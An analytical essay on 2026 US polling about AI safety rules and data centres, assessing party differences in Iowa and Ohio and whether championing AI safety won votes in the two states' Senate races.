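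The two attitudes probably overlap somewhat. Quinnipiac offered only three reasons for opposition, all local, so respondents couldn't say they opposed the building because they feared or disliked AI. In September, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and people who distrust what a company says about its models are unlikely to trust its claims about water. The AI Policy Institute's finding that a promise of guardrails cut support for a local ban also suggests a link.

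Companies can reduce the opposition more directly. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a poll in which support for statewide moratoriums softened when AI companies committed to paying for the electricity costs and limiting local environmental damage. This is what one would expect if bills and water were the main problem. Developers will like this result, but residents may be harder to persuade when a real company makes the promises and they have to enforce them.

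Public polling on data centres in Iowa or Ohio alone is hard to find, so the comparison has to rely on national polls, which may not reflect opinion in the two states very well. Both states already have many data centres, including a large Google site in Council Bluffs, Turek's home town, and a big cluster around Columbus. People who live near them know more than the average American about the tax revenue, construction jobs and power lines that come with them.

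### Are Iowa and Ohio different from the rest of the country?

There is no sign that Iowa and Ohio voters differ from voters nationally on the rules themselves. When the alternative was no regulation, support for rules was 81% in the AI Policy Institute's eight Senate states and 78% in its national sample in June, a difference within the margin of error. One of the eight states could differ much more from the national sample than the pooled figure shows, but nothing in Inquire's results suggests this.

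General opinion of AI is similar too. In the ABC News poll, 42% of Americans called AI good for society and 57% called it bad. Inquire asked whether voters viewed AI favourably, and 46% in Iowa and 45% in Ohio did, among those with an opinion. Differences of three or four points are too small to be meaningful in samples of 500, even if the questions had been the same.

Iowa and Ohio do differ from the country over which party to trust on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 42% of registered voters nationally thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29% chose Republicans. Inquire found a tie in Iowa and a four-point Republican lead in Ohio, so the Republican margin was 13 points better in Iowa than nationally and 17 points better in Ohio. Trump's 2024 margin was also better than his national one, by about 12 points in Iowa and 10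 in Ohio. Ordinary party loyalty therefore explains most of the difference, and sampling error could easily explain the rest.

Few of these voters are firmly attached to either party's position on AI. When AP-NORC offered the options, about four in ten people said they trusted neither party, and nearly two in ten said they trusted both equally. If Inquire had offered those answers, its 43% figures would probably have been much lower.

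Pollsters with quite different interests find that most Americans want binding safety rules and would accept some delay to get them, but their results differ on whether to stop development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against an uncontrolled race to build advanced AI, reported in its *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. In September 2026 the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and more than two-thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams. But only 30% chose to stop when Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, so many of the people who tell a campaign group that they want a pause would apparently accept a slowdown instead.

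## Why do Republicans like AI more and still back the rules?

Republicans like AI more than Democrats do, but are only about evenly divided on it, and most don't trust the companies that make it to put safety first. They can therefore back rules without changing their minds about the technology. Their support weakens when pollsters ask them to weigh safety against the race with China, and Republican politicians spent much of 2026 arguing over the same trade-off.

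### Inquire's results by party

Inquire concluded that the parties disagree about AI but not about the rules. Stanciuc reports that Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Democrats did. Even so, 50% of Iowa's Republicans and 56% of Ohio's preferred safety measures, while 39% and 38% preferred fewer regulations. Each sample probably included only about 200 Republicans, so the Iowa lead is uncertain. Stanciuc gives no figures for Democrats or independents.

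If Republicans made up 42% of both samples, about 79% of other voters in Iowa and 75% in Ohio must have chosen safety for the overall figure to be 67%. The share of Republicans choosing safety would then be 29 points lower than the share of other voters in Iowa and 19 points lower in Ohio. Inquire's conclusion holds only in the sense that both groups leaned the same way.

The same assumption sets a minimum for Republican support on each measure. In Iowa, 15% of voters did not support government testing. If all of them were Republicans, they would make up 36% of the Republicans in the sample, so at least 64% of Republicans supported testing. The minimum is 76% for parental controls and 86% for keeping dangerous AI from enemies. For the two bans, the minimum is below half, so Inquire's overall figures don't show whether most Iowa Republicans supported them.

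When Inquire asked voters which party they trusted more on AI, Iowans split 43% to 43% and Ohioans leaned Republican by 43% to 39%. National polls differ. Republicans led 42% to 40% in a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll put Democrats 13 points ahead. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also reported a significant Democratic advantage that month.

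Voters may be answering mostly out of party loyalty, because neither party has a clear position on AI for them to judge. Rothschild described the Democrats as "all over the map" on AI and other Republicans as more nuanced than Trump. In an April poll that Balara reported, 84% of Republicans picked their own party on AI and 13% picked the Democrats. Still, a tie on AI was good news for Republican candidates. AI was the only issue on which they led in the Times/Siena poll, where Democrats led by seven points on both the economy and immigration. That may be why a Republican pollster thought AI was worth recommending to candidates.

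### Liking AI and wanting rules

Republicans view AI more favourably than Democrats do, but they are divided on it, while most Democrats view it negatively. In a national poll from 27 February to 3 March that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, 33% of Republicans viewed AI positively and 33% negatively. Among Democrats, 20% viewed it positively and 56% negatively, and among independents, 26% viewed it positively and 48% negatively.

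People can love AI and still want rules for it, because their general opinion reflects the uses they know, while most safety rules deal with the worst things AI might do. A farmer who plans his planting with a chatbot may find it very useful and also think its maker should check whether it would help someone culture a pathogen. Similarly, people want new medicines and expect the government to test them.

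Many Republicans don't seem to know where Trump stands on AI, which may be why loyalty to him hasn't pulled them away from the rules, even though he has championed the industry. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from mid-September, found that 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president. Only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. Safety was the priority for 73% of Republicans and innovation for 18%. But only 42% thought Trump put innovation first, so most had no reason to see a conflict between wanting safety and supporting him.

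### Two polls of the Republican side

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71% of Republican voters wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced AI systems. Another 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% would let companies release AI without any testing standards. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for the group from 8 to 10 May 2026, with a margin of error of four points. The group had an interest in the result because it wants mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a permanent enforcement body.

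Support was slightly higher, at 77%, for the plan the White House was then considering, to have the government test advanced systems for national security risks before release. That question named Trump, and so did one about his remark that AI needed some safeguards, which 89% agreed with. Republicans who like Trump therefore had a reason to say yes that had nothing to do with AI. The 71% for mandatory testing is better evidence, because that question didn't mention him and offered two ways to reject a legal requirement.

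Some of the other questions were slanted. One asked respondents to choose between two quotations, "We've got to let the private sector cook" from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and "We're going to make sure that things stay safe" from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Respondents preferred Bessent's by 71% to 12%, but few people would reject a promise of safety. Another question asked them to choose between a review like the one for new medicines, compulsory government approval, and neither. Only 9% chose neither, which was the only answer available to a Republican who wanted voluntary testing.

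A Politico poll published the same month is a useful check because Politico had no comparable stake in the result. Only 13% of Trump's 2024 voters in that poll wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market, close to the 12% in the Morning Consult survey who wanted no testing standards. About three in four Trump voters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. Those are very different policies, and companies could easily accept the second.

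Politico also found a division among Trump's voters. Of those who didn't identify with his MAGA movement, 54% prioritized safe, well-regulated AI even if China developed AI faster. MAGA voters split evenly, 42% to 42%, between that and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China. Inquire's Republicans answered a similar question in a similar way, with 50% and 56% choosing safety. Roughly half of Republicans seem to put safety first when the trade-off is American leadership, and closer to three-quarters when the trade-off is vaguer.

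### Security, children or distrust of companies?

None of these pollsters asked Republicans why they wanted rules, so any explanation rests on indirect evidence. National security is a strong candidate. In the Morning Consult survey, 83% of Republicans were concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could use advanced AI to do serious harm. If security experts found that a new system posed a serious cyber or biological threat, 81% would let the government delay its release and 8% would not. Keeping dangerous AI from enemies was also Inquire's most popular measure.

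But security is also the main argument for fewer rules, as the even split among MAGA voters shows. The two positions are easier to reconcile if America writes the rules. About six in ten Republicans wanted the US to act independently on AI regulation rather than coordinate with other countries, according to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026). Yet 77% in the Morning Consult survey supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, which the question described as forcing China to accept American rules.

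The evidence that worry about children explains these results is weaker. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group, found in September 2025 that voters preferred by nine to one that Congress put child safety ahead of the AI industry's advancement, according to a release that RCN America Virginia (2025) reposted. That result covers all voters, and the question gave them little reason to side with the industry. If worry about children were the main reason for Inquire's results, its measures for children should have been the most popular. Parental controls came close, but the ban on chatbot relationships with minors was one of the two least popular measures. Worry about children also can't explain why Republicans want the government to test models for hacking.

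Most Republicans distrust technology companies. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November 2025, found that 58% of Republicans distrusted AI companies to give safety enough priority and 18% trusted them. Three-quarters thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. In the Morning Consult survey, 82% agreed that Big Tech should not police itself.

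Distrust can't be the whole explanation either. In the Demand Progress survey, Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to distrust the companies, but only five points more likely to want minimum national safety standards before a new model's release. Among Republicans, 82% wanted those standards, so at least 24% wanted them without saying they distrusted the companies. Security and distrust probably work together. Voters who fear what an enemy could do with AI have a reason to want it tested, and if they also distrust the companies, they have a reason to want someone else to do the testing.

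Worry about jobs may add to the unease. Politico found that 42% of MAGA voters and 51% of Trump's other voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. But none of the six measures Stanciuc named would protect jobs, so this worry could only have raised support for them by making people warier of AI in general.

### How wide is the party gap?

The gap between Republicans and Democrats on AI rules is small by the standards of American politics. Demand Progress asked the same people whether they worried more about too much or too little government regulation, first of AI and then of business in general. On business, 65% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation. On AI, the figures were 71% and 62%. At least 37% of Republicans therefore worried more about too little regulation of AI but not of business.

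| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about too little regulation of business | Demand Progress, November 2025 | 65% | 25% | 40 |
| Worried about too little regulation of AI | Demand Progress, November 2025 | 71% | 62% | 9 |
| Minimum safety standards before release | Demand Progress, November 2025 | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| Protecting the public before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
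| Safety before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Stricter regulation of AI | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 |

Existing law must account for part of the 31-point difference between the two gaps in the Demand Progress survey. The US already regulates business heavily and AI hardly at all, so a Republican who wants light regulation everywhere could still think AI has too little. The phrase "regulation of business" is also tied to decades of argument between the parties. The larger gap in the Reuters/Ipsos poll fits this explanation, because "stricter regulation" sounds more like a traditional Democratic policy than "safety standards" does.

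Republicans and Democrats in Iowa and Ohio almost equally favoured a government-designed test for new AI programs that make high-impact decisions. The Program for Public Consultation found support from 81% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats in Iowa (*CG Questionnaire Iowa Artificial Intelligence 2026*, 2026), and from 78% and 80% in Ohio. The parties differed more on formal review of the most advanced models before wide release. In an AI Policy Institute poll covered by the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported it.

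Agreement could shrink quickly if AI rules became a party issue. Demand Progress first asked whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, without mentioning either party, and 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said yes. It later explained that Republicans wanted to put a ban on such laws into the annual defence bill and that Democrats objected. This time, 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans said the ban should stay out of the bill, widening the gap from 10 points to 33. The second question also mentioned military funding and innovation, which could account for some of the change, but many Republicans seem willing to take their party's side once they know what it is.

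### The dispute among Republican leaders

Republican voters have had trouble working out where their party stands because its leaders disagree. Sacks and his allies hold that companies will beat China if the government leaves them alone. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), this was still the prevailing view in the White House in May, when it wanted light regulation and an end to most state AI laws. Outside groups have campaigned for part of this programme. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation* reported that Building America's Future, a pro-Trump nonprofit, bought advertisements urging Congress to pass a single federal standard to override state laws.

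Several Republican state officials have resisted the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's effort to override those laws and proposed an AI "bill of rights", which failed. In Utah, the administration told Republican legislators that it categorically opposed a bill requiring AI companies to be more open about safety. Doug Fiefia, the state representative who introduced the bill, told Politico it was "disappointing to see an unelected federal bureaucrat discourage states" from acting.

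Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee doesn't fully agree with either side. In 2025 she defeated Senator Ted Cruz's proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, arguing that states had to protect people until Congress did. She then drafted a federal bill. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, published by her office, quotes Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist, praising the bill as a single framework that would carry out Trump's policy of ending the patchwork of state rules. Wanting one national law is compatible with her objection in 2025, which was to removing state protections with nothing to replace them.

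Many Republican voters may hold a similar position. In Politico's poll, 59% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set AI rules and 24% preferred the states. But when the AI Policy Institute gave voters the option of letting states act until Congress passed its own rules, only 20% of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Republican voters can agree with the White House that the federal government should eventually make the rules and still want more rules than Sacks does.

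Conservative activists outside government pressured Trump. In March, groups including the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies formed a coalition for tougher rules and planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, asked him to test and approve the most powerful models before release. In their letter, they objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. With this populist argument for regulation, conservatives can support a new government power as a check on rich companies.

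The administration moved towards these critics and then partly back. It began the year trying to weaken state laws under Trump's December 2025 order, which a pro-Trump think tank welcomed in *AFPI Applauds Trump Administration Call for Federal AI Framework* (Mahmood, 2025). By early May, officials were talking about testing before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models. The tests that followed in the summer were voluntary. In September, Trump attacked "doomers" online, and Rothschild described his approach as "all-gas, no-brakes". Advocates and pollsters could therefore quote Trump in support of either side.

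Public First Action, an AI safety group that Anthropic helps to fund, tried to help Republicans who favoured safeguards. Former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded the group, which had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In July it announced a $15 million project to support Republican candidates. At least $7 million went first to advertisements backing Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

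Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that some of the money was also for polling conservatives about AI. Inquire's poll would have suited such a project, though Stanciuc's account doesn't connect the two. The group also planned to run ads supporting a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on chips and other sensitive technology, and members of Congress who had kept a ban on state AI laws out of the defence bill. A Republican could do either without supporting mandatory tests, so the project could help politicians who were tough on China but had promised voters nothing about how companies release their models in the US.

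## Did AI safety win votes in the two Senate races?

AI safety probably didn't win many votes in either race. Turek and Brown both won, but prices and Trump's unpopularity are enough to explain two Democratic victories in a year when the party also took Senate seats in Texas and South Carolina. AI was an issue in Ohio, but the fight was mainly over data centres. Husted lost even though he seems to have had the longest record of the four candidates on measures like the ones Inquire tested.

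Inquire based its forecast that champions of safety measures "stand to benefit" on a question about voting. In each state, over 70% of voters told Inquire that support for AI safety would make them more likely to vote for a Senate candidate, Stanciuc reports. If even a tenth of those people had switched to the same candidate because of AI, the margin would have moved by 14 points. But answers to this kind of question are a poor guide to how people vote.

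### Why "more likely" rarely means an extra vote

Most of the people who gave that answer had already picked a candidate. Skinner and Commander list an InsiderAdvantage poll of 1,200 likely Iowa voters, taken on 21 and 22 October while Inquire was still interviewing. Hinson had 47% and Turek 46%, so only 7% were undecided or preferred someone else. Even if all of that 7% told Inquire that AI safety would make them more likely to back a candidate, at least 63% of Iowa's voters must have said the same after choosing Hinson or Turek.

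As Stanciuc describes it, the question was about "a Senate candidate" in general, so respondents were free to imagine someone from their own party. A Democrat certain to vote for Turek and a Republican certain to vote for Hinson could both sincerely say they would be more likely to support a candidate who wants companies to test their models, without adding a vote to anyone's total.

Matthew Graham and Alexander Coppock studied this problem in *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021). They found that when people are asked whether some fact makes them more or less likely to support a politician or a policy, they often answer an easier question by reporting what their view is rather than how much it has changed. Someone who approves of safety testing says "more likely" because that is the closest available answer to "I approve".

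Graham and Coppock proposed telling respondents the fact, asking for their view of the candidate, and then asking what that view would have been if they had not known the fact. The difference between the two answers is the estimated effect. In experiments across four studies, this counterfactual format was much less biased than the usual question.

Suppose a pollster tells 1,000 voters that a candidate wants government testing of AI, and 520 say they would vote for her. Asked how they would vote if they didn't know her position on AI, 505 say they would still choose her. The estimated effect is 1.5 points, which is modest but useful in a close race. The usual question might have produced 700 "more likely" answers from the same group, just because 700 of them like testing.

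The counterfactual format still relies on people to imagine how they would vote if they knew less, and some will do this badly. A randomised experiment avoids this problem. The pollster tells half the sample about the candidate's position, tells the other half nothing, and compares how the two halves would vote. But if Inquire had split one of its state samples this way, the margin of error on the difference would have been almost nine points. Reducing it to two points would take about 9,600 respondents, and that expense helps explain why pollsters keep asking the counterfactual question.

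### What did the four candidates offer?

Voters can reward support for AI safety only if one candidate offers more of it than the other. In Ohio, the Republican, Husted, had the more obvious claim to doing so. He had introduced or joined several bills on chatbots and children that covered much of what Inquire tested. In July 2025, he also voted to strip the ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill. That vote was 99–1, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against removing the ban.

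Brown had left the Senate by then, so he couldn't vote on any of this. As chair of the Senate Banking Committee, he had held a hearing on AI in financial services in September 2023, but he was much better known for his views on labour and manufacturing. An Ohio parent who cared mainly about chatbot controls had a decent reason to vote for Husted.

Where AI did matter in the Ohio campaign, the issue was data centres. Lotz (2026) reported in *Democrats flip Ohio Senate seat with Sherrod Brown comeback win* that Husted's opponents called him "the face of data centers in Ohio". The label had some basis, since in 2023, as lieutenant governor, Husted had joined Governor DeWine in announcing Amazon's plan to spend about $7.8 billion on data centres in central Ohio.

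The NRSC, the Senate Republicans' campaign arm, warned that these attacks were working, and Lotz describes them as a source of "heartburn" for the party. The NRSC's warning is more credible than the same claim from Democrats would be, because the committee wanted Husted to win. But the warning doesn't measure lost votes, and party committees have other reasons to circulate alarming memos, such as getting candidates to change their message.

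Iowa voters had even less basis for choosing between the candidates on AI. Hinson voted in May 2025 for the House version of Trump's tax bill, which contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Her Democratic opponent could have attacked her over that vote. But Clayworth (2026), in *Josh Turek flips control of Senate with Iowa upset*, describes a campaign about affordability, tariffs and government ethics, including a ban on stock trading by members of Congress, and doesn't mention AI.

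Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used votes and public statements to rate every sitting member of Congress on AI policy, from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a booster. It rated both Hinson and Husted as boosters. Safety was only one of the five subjects in the score, which may explain why Husted was rated a booster despite his bills.

On the same scorecard, the two parties were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A voter who knew only a candidate's party could therefore have guessed the candidate's view of data centres fairly well, but not their view of safety testing.

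### Who spent money on AI?

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic super PAC, made the clearest attempt in either race to use AI as an issue against a candidate. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Gold (2026) reported on 23 October, in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, that the group was putting $2.5 million into advertisements against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas. A second group, Guardrails Alliance, also targeted Husted.

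According to Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute in *The AI factions* (2026), Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage writes that Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Both groups want to make AI money a liability for any politician who takes it.

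Even if Tomorrow Together had spent the whole $2.5 million in Ohio, it would have paid for only about half of one per cent of the advertising in a race that cost more than $500 million. Republicans alone spent over $200 million defending Husted, according to Lotz. Late advertisements on a new subject may do more per dollar than yet another advertisement about prices, but they would have had to be extraordinarily good to stand out.

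The two largest AI super PAC networks apparently stayed out of both Senate races. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The three competitive general-election contests the network chose were in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, according to Gage.

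The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, The Intercept). Gage's list of the network's contests includes neither of the two Senate races. It does include Ohio's 7th congressional district, where the network's candidate, Democrat Brian Poindexter, won.

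One smaller group, Alliance for a Better Future, did spend in Iowa. The group, which is pro-AI and backs Republicans, spent $171,000 supporting Hinson and about $1 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan. The Iowa spending is very unlikely to have affected the result.

Sledge found the same caution across the country. He analysed federal records up to late October and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The two big networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores in New York. He thinks the networks realised how unpopular AI was and moved to safer seats. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million unspent, so a lack of money didn't keep it out of Ohio.

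Brown had reason to expect worse. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million helping to defeat him, and the AI networks copied Fairshake's methods. Perhaps AI's backers judged that supporting Husted would hurt him more than help him. They may also have cared less about Brown than the cryptocurrency companies did when he chaired the committee that oversees much of the cryptocurrency business.

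Candidates and parties also ran AI advertisements. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats used messages about holding technology companies to account. Some estimates put the cost at $60 million. The report found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argues that political campaigns test a message carefully before paying to broadcast it, so 136 of them can't all have been wrong.

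That is a reasonable point, because private tests are often better than public polls. But the average is under $450,000 a race, which is a small sum in a competitive Senate campaign. Campaigns also copy one another. The most common theme Tech Oversight found was that big technology companies and data centres raise the cost of living or corrupt Washington. If those advertisements worked, they worked as attacks on rich companies and high bills, so their success would be little evidence of how voters respond to a promise to test AI models.

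### Did AI money or positions beat the national swing?

Turek led Hinson by 50.8% to 46.1% on election night when Skinner and Commander reported his win. *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio's 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) gives Brown a narrower lead over Husted, 48.6% to 46.5% with 87% of the vote counted.

Compared with Trump's 2024 margins, the results shifted towards the Democrats by about 18 points in Iowa and 13 in Ohio. The shift was bigger in Iowa, where AI hardly came up. The comparison is crude, because Iowa had an open seat and Ohio had an incumbent with more than $200 million of advertising behind him. Still, it shows that a Democrat could make large gains in a Republican state without talking about AI.

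Democrats did well almost everywhere. They flipped more than 40 House seats, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought they might finish with 56 seats in the Senate. In a year like that, nearly any group that targeted Republicans would appear successful. Gage reports that Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance beat all 11 of their targets, but Husted was on both lists, so they beat ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. She warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

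The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat in Los Angeles, so a national swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat. His loss is the best single piece of evidence that the AI attacks can work, but one House race in a very Democratic city is limited evidence.

Public First's results are more informative because it supported candidates from both parties who were meant to be good on AI safety. According to Gage, the Democrats it supported won and most of the Republicans lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was an exception. Stan, citing Fortune's count of the closest races, reports that most Republicans lost regardless of which side of the AI fight supported them.

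In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Singer's loss suggests that support for AI safety did not outweigh party affiliation in 2026, though he might have lost by more without his position on AI.

Newsweek drew a stronger conclusion from its scorecard. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were AI boosters, and presented pro-AI records as a reason for defeat. Readers can't judge that claim without knowing how many boosters survived in equally difficult seats. If 87% of all vulnerable Republicans had booster scores, boosters would have lost at about the same rate as the others, and the figure would not be evidence that pro-AI records hurt them.

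### How much did AI matter to voters?

Measures of AI's salience, meaning how much it matters to voters when they choose a candidate, range from almost zero to more than half. In a New York Times/Siena poll in October, voters could name any issue as the most important one for their vote, and fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan of Cygnal said AI was "literally the bottom option" in his firm's survey, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

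The figure was very different in NBC's exit poll, which surveyed people who had just voted. Gage reports that 56% of them called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took its title from exit polling in which a majority called data centres a top issue.

| Poll | What respondents could say | Result for AI or data centres |
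|---|---|---|
| Times/Siena, October | Any one issue, as the most important | Under 0.5% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |
| National survey reported by Jain, May–June | Their two most important issues | 6% |
| NBC exit poll, November | How big a factor AI and data centres were | 56% crucial or major |

The results are compatible because the questions were so different. Voters who must pick one issue have to weigh AI against the price of food and the president, while voters asked about AI on its own can call it "major" along with any number of other issues. The exit poll figure probably also includes people who dislike data centres and used the question to say so. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community.

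Neither figure measures how many votes AI moved. Few people named AI as their top issue, but it could have affected the votes of others too. The 56% includes loyal Democrats who would have voted for Brown anyway.

Evidence for the other explanations is much stronger. *Iowa General Election 2026*, YouGov's October poll, found that 54% of likely voters disapproved of Trump's job performance, including 49% who strongly disapproved, while 46% approved. Any Republican would struggle in a state where about half of likely voters strongly disapprove of a Republican president. Navigator Research found in August that 68% of likely voters across Alaska, Iowa, Ohio and Texas rated the economy negatively, and they blamed Trump and Republicans more than Democrats by 11 points. On the war with Iran, disapproval of Trump exceeded approval by 22 points.

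Navigator Research also found that only 40% of respondents thought a Republican senator would stand up to Trump in the state's interest. That may have hurt Husted and Hinson regardless of what they had said about chatbots. Navigator Research leans Democratic, but YouGov's figures for Trump in Iowa and the election results suggest the same.

AI could also have affected votes through these bigger issues. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argued in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that people didn't vote on AI alone, but that it probably added to their worries about the economy and corruption. Someone who blames a data centre for her electricity bill may tell a pollster that she voted on the cost of living. The polls would then count her vote under prices, making AI look less important than it was.

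Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard a vaguer complaint from voters. "They weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI," he said at the event Mills covered. In his account, they felt the world was changing too fast and escaping their control. If he is right, a candidate might gain more by reassuring voters that someone would be in charge of AI than by endorsing any of the ten measures.

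### Could AI have tipped Ohio?

AI safety could have won enough votes to decide either race, because both were close. Brown led by 2.1 points, so he would have fallen behind if just over 1% of voters had switched to Husted. In Iowa, about 2.4% would have had to switch. Data centres were prominent enough in Ohio for a 1% effect to be plausible. Zuckerman and Tobias wrote that affordability and data centre expansion "played heavily" in the campaign, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reached a similar view of several key races nationally.

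Local votes in Ohio also show that the anger was real. Almost 20 of the 41 local measures on data centres nationwide were in Ohio, and the industry lost all of them. Gage reports that its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. But people who voted against a data centre in their town could vote for either Senate candidate on the same ballot, and many of them must have voted for Husted.

Brown's reputation, the war, tariffs, turnout and Trump's ratings could each have been worth a point in Ohio and supplied the margin, so it makes little sense to credit one of them. Even if data centres did supply the margin, that wouldn't support Inquire's forecast, because its advice was about "common-sense safety measures", and Stanciuc doesn't list restrictions on data centres among them.

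Hashim concluded that AI did not decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. He still expected the election to matter a great deal for AI. With 56 senators, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and he predicted that a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models would pass in the first months of 2027. He also thought members of Congress would be less afraid of the industry's money after its losses.

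Irwin and colleagues expected voters to judge in 2028 whether politicians had managed to do anything about AI, and to watch the Democrats most closely because they had won. Neither prediction depends on whether the issue of AI helped anyone win a seat, since the new majority will write the laws either way.

Politicians might draw the wrong lessons from the election results, which reveal little about voters. Hashim wrote that the safety PACs "won big", which is true of the Democrats they backed but mostly false of the Republicans. A Republican senator might conclude from that record that supporting AI safety offers no protection in a bad year, while a Democrat might conclude that it wins elections.

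### What would test the forecast?

The two Democratic wins don't show whether candidates benefit from championing AI safety. Husted championed some safety measures and lost, but nobody knows whether he would have lost by more without them. Turek won with hardly any AI message, so his result doesn't show what a stronger one would have done. The forecast is also too vague to test, because "stand to benefit" could mean a gain of ten percentage points or of 0.1.

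The most direct evidence would come from a randomised test in which researchers show some voters a real advertisement about AI safety and others an unrelated one, then ask all of them how they would vote. The effects are likely to be small. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people, and the average one moved vote choice by about 0.7 points. If AI safety advertisements did clearly better than advertisements about prices or health care, that would support Inquire's advice to candidates, who have to choose what to spend money on.

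In another kind of experiment, researchers show people pairs of invented candidates whose party, views on tariffs and abortion, and position on AI are assigned at random. They can then measure how much a safety position affects people's choices when they also have other information they would have in a real election. A position that 85% of people approve of by itself may matter very little once they know each candidate's party.

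Election results could also provide evidence. Newsweek's scorecard rates every member of Congress, with separate scores for safety and data centres. Researchers could use those scores to compare Republicans in similar districts and see whether those who favoured safeguards did better than Trump's 2024 vote would predict. Politicians who support AI rules may also be more moderate or more careful in other ways, so researchers would need to account for that before attributing any advantage to their position on AI.

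Ohio is an unusually good place to test whether data centres affected the vote, because Brown was on the ballot in both 2024 and 2026. Researchers could check whether his vote share rose more in the communities that voted on data centres than in similar ones nearby. Those communities probably had a measure on the ballot because they were already angrier about data centres, but if Brown gained no more there than elsewhere, it would be hard to argue that the issue won him the seat.
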